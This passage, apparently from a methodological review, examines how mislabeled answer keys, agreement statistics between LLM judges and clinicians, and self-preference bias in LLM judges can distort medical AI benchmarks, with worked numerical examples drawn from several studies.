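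Using GPT-5 both to label patients' records and to judge the trained model's notes created a further risk. Suppose a patient's records mention low mood and poor sleep, and GPT-5 labels the patient as having depression. If the trained model then writes a note with the same symptoms, GPT-5 may judge that the note discloses depression. The study would count this as a correctly recovered diagnosis, although no doctor had made one. Ronaghi and colleagues corrected both sets of labels before calculating their main results.

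### Independent and shared errors

The effect of a wrong label on a model's score depends on whether the model makes the same mistake. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 of 100 items, and two models each truly answer 80 correctly. If the first model never matches a wrong label, it scores between 70 and 80 against the key. If the second repeats all ten of the key's errors, it scores 90.

| | First model | Second model |
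|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 sound items | 72 | 80 |
| Correct on the 10 faulty items | 8 | 0 |
| True number correct | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong labels matched | 0 | 10 |
| Benchmark score | 72 | 90 |

The two models are equally accurate, but the benchmark scores them 18 points apart because the first loses credit for eight correct answers and the second gains credit for ten wrong ones.

Wrong labels do little harm to the ranking if the models' errors are independent of the key's and rarely match a wrong label by chance. On a 100-item benchmark, a key with ten wrong labels would lower every model's score by about a tenth, so a model that answered 80 items correctly would score about 72, and one that answered 70 correctly would score about 63. Shared errors can reverse the ranking. A model that answered only 63 of the correctly labeled items correctly but repeated all ten of the key's errors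 would score 73 and beat the first model, despite answering 17 fewer items correctly.

Accidental matches are more likely for some labels than others. A model would hardly ever get an anion gap of −2.75 by chance, so that answer would strongly suggest that it had also used haemoglobin as albumin. A wrong CURB-65 score is easier to match by chance because only six scores are possible.

Models trained on the original MedCalc-Bench labels are the most likely to share the key's errors. GPT-4 may also share them, since it could misread a note the same way when taking the test as when making the key. This would resemble self-preference, even though scripts do the grading. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models that Khandekar and colleagues tested, but that may be because it was the strongest model. Grading the models' saved answers against a corrected key would help show whether shared errors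 raised its score.

An audit by a model can also miss errors that the model shares with GPT-4. If Gemini misread a note in the same way as GPT-4, the new label matched the old one and nobody sent the case to a physician. Any such errors are among the 601 labels on which the two keys agreed, and finding them would require physicians to recompute a random sample of those labels too.

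## Agreement between model judges and clinicians

If a model judge agrees with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agree with one another, researchers may conclude that it can score answers without them. This argument from parity appears in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which describes a collection of 37 medical benchmarks and credits its judges with "beating clinician–clinician agreement". The argument depends on four premises:

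- The judge agrees with clinicians as closely as they agree with one another.
- Clinicians agree closely enough to set a useful standard.
- A judge that reaches the same verdicts is assessing the same things, so it will keep agreeing on new cases.
- The clinicians' verdicts are correct.

### How often researchers check their judges

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that many researchers test these premises lightly or not at all. Li, Akhtar and colleagues examined 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, and Li, Li and colleagues examined 134. The reviews cover much of the same period, so some studies probably appear in both.

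Most studies in both reviews used OpenAI models as judges. In the smaller review, GPT-family models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies (73%), and 27 studies used no other family. In the larger review, 90 of the 134 studies (67%) used an OpenAI judge.

Of the 49 studies, 13 used no human evaluators, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested their judges for bias. Three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two tested whether a judge favoured its own answers, and one tested for a preference for long answers.

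Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that agreement with humans depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Partly structured assessment | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

This order makes sense because checking whether a note lists a patient's medications is easier than assessing the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But the ranges combine different measures. For example, the 0.47 from MedHELM is an intraclass correlation, while HealthBench's results in the same row are macro F1 scores. The gaps between the rows may therefore partly reflect how researchers measured agreement.

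Li, Li and colleagues reported the measures separately. The median agreement rate was 0.83 across 13 studies, the median kappa was 0.78 across 10, and the median correlation with experts' scores was 0.69 across 13. These figures are respectable, but they come from a small share of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judges did badly may have been less likely to report the result.

The choice of human reference can also change the measured agreement. In one study in the larger review, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree, because if they split on a yes-or-no question, either answer counts as agreement.

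### HealthBench and MedHELM

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions on rubric criteria with physicians' decisions. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, macro F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither range is high, since flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 if physicians marked half the criteria as met.

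*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher F1 of 0.79 for GPT-4.1 and attributes it to the same OpenAI paper. This is above both ranges, so the two accounts conflict unless they describe different averages. The lower figures have the advantage of a human comparison.

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) scored answers with a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings. To validate the jury, they had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers on the same criteria, with at least two clinicians per answer. They also tested two older automatic measures: ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore, which compares the two using embeddings.

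| Intraclass correlation | Jury and clinicians | BERTScore and clinicians | ROUGE-L and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to patients | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The jury's lead over the clinicians is far too small to establish with a sample of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's score of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the jury did worse than both the clinicians and ROUGE-L.

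BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians overall, but *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* rejects it as a substitute for clinical judgment because it cannot assess medical accuracy or safety. By that standard, parity with clinicians is not enough to qualify the jury as a substitute either.

The comparison also favoured the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared it with the clinicians' average rating, but they compared clinicians with one another in pairs. An average is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to agree with. The size of this advantage can be estimated from the correlation r between two raters, which is related to this form of the intraclass correlation by

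ICC = 2r / (1 + r)

An intraclass correlation of 0.43 implies that r is about 0.27. If all clinicians are equally reliable, another clinician's correlation with the average of two colleagues would be

r / √((1 + r) / 2) ≈ 0.34

That corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.5, so by this estimate the jury's 0.47 is slightly below what one more clinician would have achieved. The difference is again too small to matter, but the claim that the jury did better than clinicians seems to depend on the unequal comparison.

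### Why low agreement makes parity easy

A model judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another while making as many mistakes as they do. For example, if physicians mark rubric criteria as met or not met and are each right 95% of the time, two of them will agree on 90.5% of criteria (0.95² + 0.05²), assuming all errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a judge must also be right 95% of the time to agree with them as often.

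| Accuracy of each physician | Agreement between two physicians | Accuracy a judge needs for parity | Agreement of a perfect judge with a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, a judge that is right about 70% of criteria reaches parity. Low agreement also makes it harder to tell good judges from bad ones. This judge and a perfect one differ by 27 percentage points in their agreement with the most accurate physicians, but by only 12 with the least accurate. A 12-point difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 56 answers.

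Physicians may also disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer. In that case, a judge that agrees with one of them has not made a mistake, but its score depends partly on which physicians the researchers recruited. A more precise rubric might solve this problem, but a better judge would not.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose that a chain of judges in low-risk research may produce errors in up to 30% of cases, because HealthBench's physicians reached a macro F1 of at most 0.73. For clinical uses, they propose stricter limits of 10% and 5%. The 30% limit seems too generous, because a macro F1 of 0.73 does not mean that physicians disagreed on 27% of criteria, and disagreement among physicians does not make a judge's errors harmless.

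Parity with clinicians is more informative when the clinicians agree well with one another. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared the votes of ten models on whether a clinical summary contained particular facts with the majority vote of seven physicians. The jury of models had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, but a formal test showed that the jury was not meaningfully worse than one physician. A cheaper jury of three models also passed this test. Comparing ten votes with one person's opinion again favours the models, but the evidence is much stronger than MedHELM's because the task is narrow and the reference combines seven opinions. The evidence for NOHARM's grader, which also matched physicians' agreement with one another, is similarly strong.

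*From Scores to Steps* used a model judge to classify the errors that models made in medical calculations. The judge agreed reasonably well with experts on well-defined errors, such as missing inputs, but it did not consistently agree with experts more than non-experts did.

### The South African jury study

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) compared a jury of language models with clinicians, using 300 cases from South African public hospitals that included laboratory results and scans. A panel of two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians examined each case and agreed on a diagnosis. The panels then scored 330 diagnoses against their own: 300 from language models and 30 from the doctors who had treated the patients.

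Each diagnosis received up to four scores from 1 to 5, covering the main diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of other conditions that could explain the symptoms), the clinical reasoning, and the patient's safety if doctors acted on the diagnosis. The treating doctors had not recorded their reasoning, so the panels could not score it.

The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each model received the panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer and scored the same diagnoses on the same scales. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores.

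A second set of human panels rescored 30 of the language models' diagnoses for comparison. Like the jury, these panels saw the first panel's conclusions but not the full case.

The jury scored lower than the first panels by about 0.9 points for the main diagnosis and for safety, 1.0 for reasoning and 1.3 for the differential diagnosis. The second panels scored only 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than the first. However, the jury agreed more closely with the first panels than the second panels did on the order of the diagnoses (Spearman's rank correlation). This difference in agreement was much smaller on weighted kappa, which depends on the scores themselves and not only on their order.

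| Score | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panels | Weighted kappa: jury | Weighted kappa: second panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The second panels' figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 diagnoses. For the main diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for their rank correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.67, which nearly reaches the jury's 0.68. Rouillard and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the 30 diagnoses and compared the jury with the second panels on each resample. Depending on the score, the jury had the higher rank correlation in 76% to almost 100% of the resamples and the higher weighted kappa in 39% to 87%. The jury was therefore probably better at ordering diagnoses,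 but the evidence that it agreed better on the scores themselves is weak.

The agreement between the first and second panels may also understate how well physicians can agree, because the first panels had read the full records and the second had not. The jury had not seen the records either, so comparing it with the second panels is fair, but two panels that had both read the records might have agreed more closely.

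The jury's most useful result for a benchmark is its ranking of systems. Rouillard and colleagues ranked eight sources of diagnoses by a weighted average of three of the scores. The jury's ranking and the panels' had a Kendall's tau of 0.78, where 1 means an identical order. About three of the 28 possible pairs were therefore in the opposite order, and several of the systems had nearly equal scores anyway. Averaging over many cases removes much of the noise in individual scores, so a judge can rank systems well even if its score for a single patient is unreliable.

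The jury saw the experts' diagnoses, so the study tested whether models can compare an answer with a key, not whether they could diagnose the patients or write the key. A benchmark that used this jury would still need two physicians to study each case, though it could then score any number of new models without them.

The jury also helped find doubtful reference diagnoses. It scored models' diagnoses against the treating doctors' diagnoses, and when the models' safety scores were low, the expert panels were more likely to disagree with the treating doctors. The panels disagreed in 137 of the 300 cases overall, but this share is inflated because the researchers had chosen about half the cases for their low scores. A benchmark builder could use the same method to decide which entries in an answer key physicians should check first.

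### Calibrating the jury's scores

A judge that is consistently strict is easier to correct than one that is erratic. Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury with isotonic regression, which looks for the function f that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²

where x_i is the judge's score for diagnosis i and y_i is the panel's. The only restriction is that a higher score from the judge can never become a lower calibrated score.

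Suppose panels gave an average score of 2.8 to the diagnoses a judge scored 2, 2.6 to those it scored 3, and 4.1 to those it scored 4. The first two averages are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. If those two groups are the same size, judge scores of 2 and 3 both become 2.7, and a score of 4 becomes 4.1.

The researchers fitted 12 such functions, one for each judge and type of score. They tested the functions by fitting them on four-fifths of the diagnoses and applying them to the remaining fifth. Calibration removed the average difference between the jury's scores and the panels' scores. The jury's typical error (root mean squared error) fell from about 1.4 points to 1.0 for the main diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety. Weighted kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for the main diagnosis but only from 0.33 to 0.36 for safety. Rank correlations hardly changed, as expected from a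 method that cannot reverse the order of a judge's scores.

After calibration, the jury equalled or beat the second panels on nearly every measure. The comparison favoured the jury, because its scores had been adjusted to match the first panels' generosity, using hundreds of those panels' scores. The second panels' scores were not adjusted, and with only 30 diagnoses there was little data for doing so.

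*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) then used the calibrated jury for its main comparison of ten models, which included about 3,000 diagnoses. Four of the ten, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, had contributed no diagnoses to the calibration sample. The correction should still work if the jury scores these four as strictly as the others. If the jury is more lenient toward the style of newer models, their calibrated scores would be too high. Having a panel score a few dozen diagnoses from each new model would show whether this happens.

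### Severe errors: 4 of 95 and 2 of 12

Rouillard and colleagues paid particular attention to dangerous diagnoses that an evaluator considered safe. They counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and the other evaluator, either the jury or a second panel, scored it at least three points higher. The jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the second panels.

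The percentages correspond to 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and, most likely, 2 in 12 for the second panels. (One in 6 would also be 16.7%, but 2 in 12 fits better with the researchers' calculation of a 96.3% probability that the jury's rate was lower.) The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 10% for the jury and 5% to 45% for the panels. With one error fewer, the panels' rate would have been 8.3%. The result suggests that the jury did not miss more dangers than physicians, but is too uncertain to show that the jury missed fewer.

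The jury's strictness also reduced its severe errors. A judge that usually scores safety about a point too low will seldom score it three points too high, and one that rated every diagnosis dangerous would make no severe errors. A fuller comparison would also count the safe diagnoses that each evaluator rated dangerous, because these false alarms could unfairly lower a model's benchmark score.

Combining three judges did little to prevent severe errors. At least one judge made such an error in eight cases, and at least two made it in five of those. The jury's error rate was slightly higher than that of o3 alone, which made 3 errors in 95.

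Some of these errors came more from missing information than from poor judgment. In one case, the panel considered a diagnosis dangerous because doctors manage strokes differently in younger patients, but the judges' prompt did not include the patient's age. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies they reviewed had examined whether judges received and used such details. Adding the patient's age to the prompt would be an easy improvement.

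### Reaching the same verdict for different reasons

A model judge and a clinician can both rate an answer as incomplete because of different omissions, and an agreement score would still count their ratings as a match. DeLucia and colleagues studied this with chatbot answers to patients' questions. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's criticism was instead that the answer did not mention warning signs or conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

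The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini on two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers in which clinicians noted omissions and rated the harm those omissions could cause. The other dataset has 1,281 conversations selected from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 labeled which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met, so the reference labels for this dataset come partly from a model.

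The first test used AUC to measure whether judges could separate complete answers from incomplete ones. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen complete answer than to a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert, and the highest on HealthBench was 0.66. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers, which is no better than choosing them at random.

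Changing the prompt made some judges look much better without improving their ability to tell incomplete answers from complete ones. With one rubric, adding worked examples and instructions to look for omissions raised Llama's F1 score for finding incomplete HealthBench answers from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. The new prompt made Llama stricter, and because most of the answers were incomplete, it was right more often. Researchers who reported only F1 could mistake this for better medical judgment.

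GPT-5 Mini then compared the model judges' explanations for their verdicts with the clinicians' explanations and classified whether they raised the same concern.

| Shared verdict | Same concern | Partly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (8,725 pairs) | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete (6,211 pairs) | 49.4% | about 1% | 49.3% |

When the judges' verdicts differed from the clinician's, the judges were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of false alarms concerned omissions that the clinician considered inessential. In 49% to 77% of the cases where the judge wrongly accepted an answer, it did not identify the clinician's concern. If a developer used such a judge to improve a chatbot, the chatbot might learn to add warnings that clinicians consider unnecessary while still leaving out the important one.

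These results suggest that a judge can reach the same verdicts as a clinician without assessing the same things, but they have limits. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, served as a judge and also compared the reasons, and a stronger model might have done both better. More importantly, the comparison does not include a second clinician. The two clinicians who edited the key in *Green Shielding* rarely agreed on which diagnoses were missing, so two clinicians might give different reasons for calling a chatbot's answer incomplete almost as often as a clinician and a model do.

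The difference between this study and the South African one is probably due in large part to the information the judges had. The South African jury could compare each diagnosis with an expert's, while most of DeLucia and colleagues' judges had only a general rubric and had to work out what was missing. Clinicians can reduce this problem by writing specific criteria in advance, but this takes more of their time.

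### Agreement in a different setting

A model judge that agrees with clinicians in one setting may not do so in another. Rouillard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues of clinical support in Rwanda, in which even the best judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. Some judges were consistently too critical and others too lenient. The judges did significantly worse when the text was in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's most widely spoken language, and they missed demographic biases that local doctors spotted.

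Averaging the 11 criteria could have hidden these weaknesses. For example, if a judge matches experts on clarity and relevance but misses bias, its average may look acceptable even though researchers need it to detect bias. The Kinyarwanda result also means that validating a judge in English is not enough for a benchmark that includes other languages. Newer models may handle Kinyarwanda better, but finding out whether they judge it well would require a new comparison with clinicians who speak it.

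Small changes to the material can also reduce agreement. Li, Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 after the researchers altered them. A judge must recognise altered or unusual answers because those often contain the errors. Agreement on a sample of ordinary answers may therefore overstate how well the judge will do on altered or unusual ones.

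### Agreement and correctness

A judge that agrees perfectly with clinicians can still be wrong, because it shares their mistakes. When agreement is only partial, the judge's accuracy also depends on where the two disagree. Suppose a physician panel is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no criteria and a judge agrees with the panel on 80 of them. If the 20 disagreements are exactly the panel's mistakes, the judge is right about all 100 criteria. If all 20 fall on criteria that the panel got right, the judge repeats the panel's 20 mistakes, adds 20 of its own, and is right about only 60.

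In one case from the South African study, a judge lost credit because the panel was wrong. The panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score because it seemed to omit tuberculosis, but tuberculosis was on the list. The comparison counted the models' higher safety score as a severe error. The jury had only four severe errors, so one such case could make a noticeable difference.

The opposite problem is harder to detect. Each judge received the panel's diagnosis as the correct answer, so if a panel misdiagnosed a patient, the judges would give low scores to a model that had found the right disease. The second panels saw the same diagnosis and might well do the same, in which case agreement would be high even though the scores were wrong.

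Judges and clinicians can also share mistakes without seeing each other's answers. For example, both may have learned the older rule for converting methadone to morphine. A judge that applied the current rule would agree less with those clinicians and so look worse.

DeLucia and colleagues show that agreement can be misleading when the reference labels also come from a model. On HealthBench, they had judges check each answer against the clinicians' own criteria, the same method GPT-4.1 had used to produce the reference labels. The judges' AUC jumped to between 0.85 and 0.93, but they excluded these results from their conclusions because the judges were largely reproducing GPT-4.1's grading.

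Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. When Bedi and colleagues' team tried different juries of three for MedHELM, the average correlations between the juries' scores were above 0.85. This shows that the results did not depend much on the choice of judges, but judges with the same gap in their knowledge would also agree. Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

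3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.061

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the reviewers consider a plausible worst case for judges from the same model family, the combined error rate of three judges rises to about 11%. Three judges then cost three times as much as one but remove only about a quarter of the errors.

Researchers can measure correctness more directly by testing judges on answers with known errors. For example, they could change a weekly dose to a daily one in a sound treatment plan and see whether the judge detects the error. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend including both minor and life-threatening errors to check that a judge treats them differently. None of the 49 studies in their review had done this.

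## What self-preference is and how it could reach the answer key

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that ranks its own answer first is not necessarily biased, because that answer may be the best one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe the bias as a model scoring its own text above other text that human annotators consider equally good. They use "self" to mean only that the same model wrote and scored the text, without claiming that it has any concept of itself.

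Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference using the rubric criteria that a model's answers fail. The share of these criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met is the judge's overestimation rate for that model.

self-preference ratio = (overestimation rate for the judge's own answers) / (average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers)

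A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. One that wrongly passes 15% of every model's failures is merely lenient and has a ratio of 1. Pombal and colleagues measure family preference by putting related models' answers in the numerator instead of the judge's own. They keep related models out of the denominator because a judge that favoured its whole family would otherwise seem less biased towards itself than it is.

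### Effects that resemble self-preference

Four other effects can make a judge seem to favour itself:

| Effect | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified preference | The judge ranks its own answer first because only that answer mentions the patient's allergy | Clinicians who do not know the authors rank it first too |
| Family preference | The judge gives extra credit to another model from its developer | Judges from other families give the same answer less credit |
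| Liking for familiar wording | The judge favours phrases it would have used, whoever wrote them | The preference disappears between texts that the judge finds equally predictable |
| Shared ignorance | The judge believes an outdated dose conversion and accepts any answer that uses it | The judge accepts the same mistake from unrelated models |

Self-preference is most easily confused with errors that a model makes both when answering and when judging. A model that has learned a false claim will include it in an answer and then fail to mark it wrong as a judge. It would also miss the same error in an answer written by someone else, so hiding the author's name would not help.

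### Self-recognition and predictable text

The first explanations came from experiments with GPT-4 and other models of its time. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model, and all three tended to choose their own. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

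The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

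The correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the preference could have been justified. When the summaries changed places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%. The researchers averaged the results from both orders to reduce this problem.

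Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

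Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference by comparing each judge's choices with those of people who had seen the same two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its own answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.5%) where they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. It may overstate the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and the other 12% could include many close calls, on which a fair judge would also often disagree with people.

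They then tested the explanation on six open models. Most of these judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, whether the judge had written the answer made no significant difference once perplexity was taken into account. This suggests that familiar wording matters more than authorship. However, they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it.

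More recent evidence also supports a role for predictability. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, with no judge scoring its own text. Judges found text from their own family much more predictable, with perplexities of about 2, compared with 4 for other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the researchers do not treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference.

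If predictability explains much of the bias, a judge can favour its own work without recognising it. The bias could then affect even short texts such as answer options, which contain little that a model could recognise as its own.

### Justified and harmful preference

Questions with checkable answers make it possible to separate good judgment from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

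When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge. Stronger judges tended to show this harmful preference more often in such cases, although they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

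The two mathematics figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 960 of 1,000 pairs. It chooses its own answer in all 960, and also in 34 of the 40 pairs where it is wrong. Then 96.6% of its votes for itself are justified, yet it misjudges 85% of the pairs where it should have chosen the other model. The same tendency would cause many more wrong judgments between two equally good models, and people need benchmarks most for those comparisons.

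Pombal and colleagues found that precise scoring criteria do not prevent self-preference. They used programming problems whose criteria could be checked by running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so both kinds of mistake were rare. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges were significantly more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models.

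Misunderstood problems may also explain some of the programming result. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write faulty code and later pass that code as a judge for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty, but a problem can be hard for one model and easy for the rest.

### How much of the bias survives a control

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may simply find the question too hard to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured support as the probability the judge gave to voting for an answer:

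excess = (support for its own wrong answer) − (support for another model's wrong answer)

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to general knowledge questions an average support of 62%. This was about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which implies an average of about 43% for those. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore a general difficulty in spotting wrong answers to these questions.

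Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The control reversed GPT-4's result on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries, so the best-known early example of self-preference may have been mostly measurement error. The reversal is less certain than the results with checkable answers, because it rests on 163 summaries and GPT-5 decided which of them were inferior.

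The average is low, but models differ widely, and three of the strongest judges kept an excess of 17 to 23 points on general knowledge. The control might also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a model related to the judge, subtracting the judge's support for it removes family preference along with uncertainty. Shared mistakes are less of a concern, since Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

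A judge that guesses when it is uncertain about hard questions gives undeserved credit to every model that gets them wrong, which narrows the gap between good and bad models. Self-preference gives the extra credit to one model, which can change the ranking. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that measurement problems may account for most reported self-preference, and that researchers still disagree about what causes the rest.

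### Adjusting for quality and strictness

The simplest measure of bias is the gap between the score a judge gives itself and the average score it gives others, but this gap is larger for better models. Awuni and colleagues found that the equivalent gap for families correlated at 0.95 with the families' quality. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased at 16 points, while Yi, the weakest, looked unbiased. They then compared each family's support from its own judge with its support from the other judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

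Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, apply a similar correction to scores. They start with the gap between a judge's score for itself and its average score for others, then subtract the same gap as the other judges see it:

excess = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (peers' score for the judge's model − peers' score for others)

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 80 and other models' answers 60, while its peers give them 72 and 66.

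| | Judge's own model | Other models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the judge | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Scores from its peers | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Excess | | | 14 |

The peers also consider the judge's answers better, so 6 of the 20 points seem justified and the other 14 do not. The judge's general strictness does not affect the gap, which would still be 20 if it took ten points off every answer. The measure does not show whether the judge was too generous to itself or too harsh on its rivals, but either would distort the ranking.

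In K-Bench, which tests nine models on 178 real scientific requests, two of the three judges were also among the models tested. Grok 4.5 had an excess of only 0.11 on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of 0.83, about twice the difference between the top two models in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues had no human scores, so they could not tell whether this was a preference for models from the same family or a genuine disagreement about quality.

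The adjusted measure can also mistake a wide spread of scores for favouritism. If a judge spreads its scores three times as widely as its peers, a justified gap of 6 becomes 18, and the measure would show an excess of 12 even if the judge had no favouritism. Comparing ranks instead of scores largely avoids this problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compare ranks for medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

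The peers may be biased too. If favouring their own answers added 3 points to the 66 in the example, the fair figure would be 63, the justified gap 9 and the excess 11. The peers can also be wrong about a case that the judge understands better, and the measure would then count the judge's correct opinion as bias.

### How the bias could enter the answer key

These measures concern scoring, but a similar preference could also shape the answer key. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

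1. A model proposes options that reflect its own wording and clinical habits.
2. A related model filters and merges the options according to what it finds plausible.
3. Clinicians rate only the options that survive.
4. The key therefore covers that family's answers better than other families' answers.

Suppose a patient's case has ten appropriate actions. Models from family A tend to recommend eight of them, and models from family B also tend to recommend eight, six of which are the same. If only a model from family A writes the options, the answer key has eight entries. Family A can then score 8 out of 8 and family B only 6 out of 8, although each recommends eight of the ten appropriate actions. This gap would remain even if the clinicians rated all eight entries correctly.

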